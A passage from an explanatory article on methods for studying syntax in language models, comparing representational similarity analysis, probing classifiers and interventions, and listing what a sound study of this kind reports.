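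RoBERTa's low score may also be due more to the probe than to the vectors. In the test with 14 patterns, a network trained and tested on RoBERTa's markers reached 0.789, so the markers contain information about structure. Nastase and Merlo's results still show that the cosine between two vectors is a poor guide to what the vectors encode, at least in models of the BERT family. Nastase and Merlo did not test generative models.

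### What RSA, probes and interventions can show

Unlike RSA and probes, an intervention changes part of a model's internal activity and measures the effect on its predictions. Setting a rogue dimension to zero is a simple example. To test syntax, a researcher could give the model "The doctors by the cars", shift its hidden states toward singular along the direction that separates plural subjects from singular ones, and check whether the model becomes more likely to continue with "is" than "are".

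| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High RSA score | Sentences with similar trees tend to have similar vectors, in this set of sentences | Which shared property is responsible, and whether the model uses it |
| Accurate probe | The vectors contain enough information to predict the property | How prominent the property is, whether the probe relied on other cues, and whether the model uses it |
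| Intervention with the expected effect | The model's predictions depend on what the researcher changed | Whether the change affected only syntax, and whether the model works the same way normally |

RSA scores and probes can't show that a model uses syntactic structure, because they don't measure what later layers do with it. If two copies of a model are identical through layer 7, but the later layers of only one use the syntactic information there, both copies will still have the same RSA scores and probe accuracies at layer 7. Acevedo and colleagues removed syntactic centroids from DeepSeek-V3's vectors, but this doesn't show that the model uses syntax either, because they examined the altered vectors and not the model's predictions.

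Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that an RSA match between an image network and the brain doesn't establish that they work by the same mechanism.

Interventions have weaknesses too. A shifted vector may be unlike anything the model normally produces, and a change meant to alter grammatical number may also alter meaning. A shift of the same size in a random direction is a useful control. An intervention that has no effect is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

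### What a sound study reports

- How the researchers chose the sentences, how long they are and how many different structures they contain.
- The pooling method, the distance measure and the kernel's λ, with results for both original and standardised vectors.
- The correlation at every layer, not just the best one.
- A permutation test that shuffles sentences, and a margin of error from resampling sentences or templates.
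- Scores for length, for a bag of words and for an untrained baseline, along with the partial correlation that remains after controlling for length and words.
- Results on a second set of sentences in which the most likely confounds differ.
- A conclusion about distances between vectors, with no claim that the model uses syntax unless an intervention supports it.
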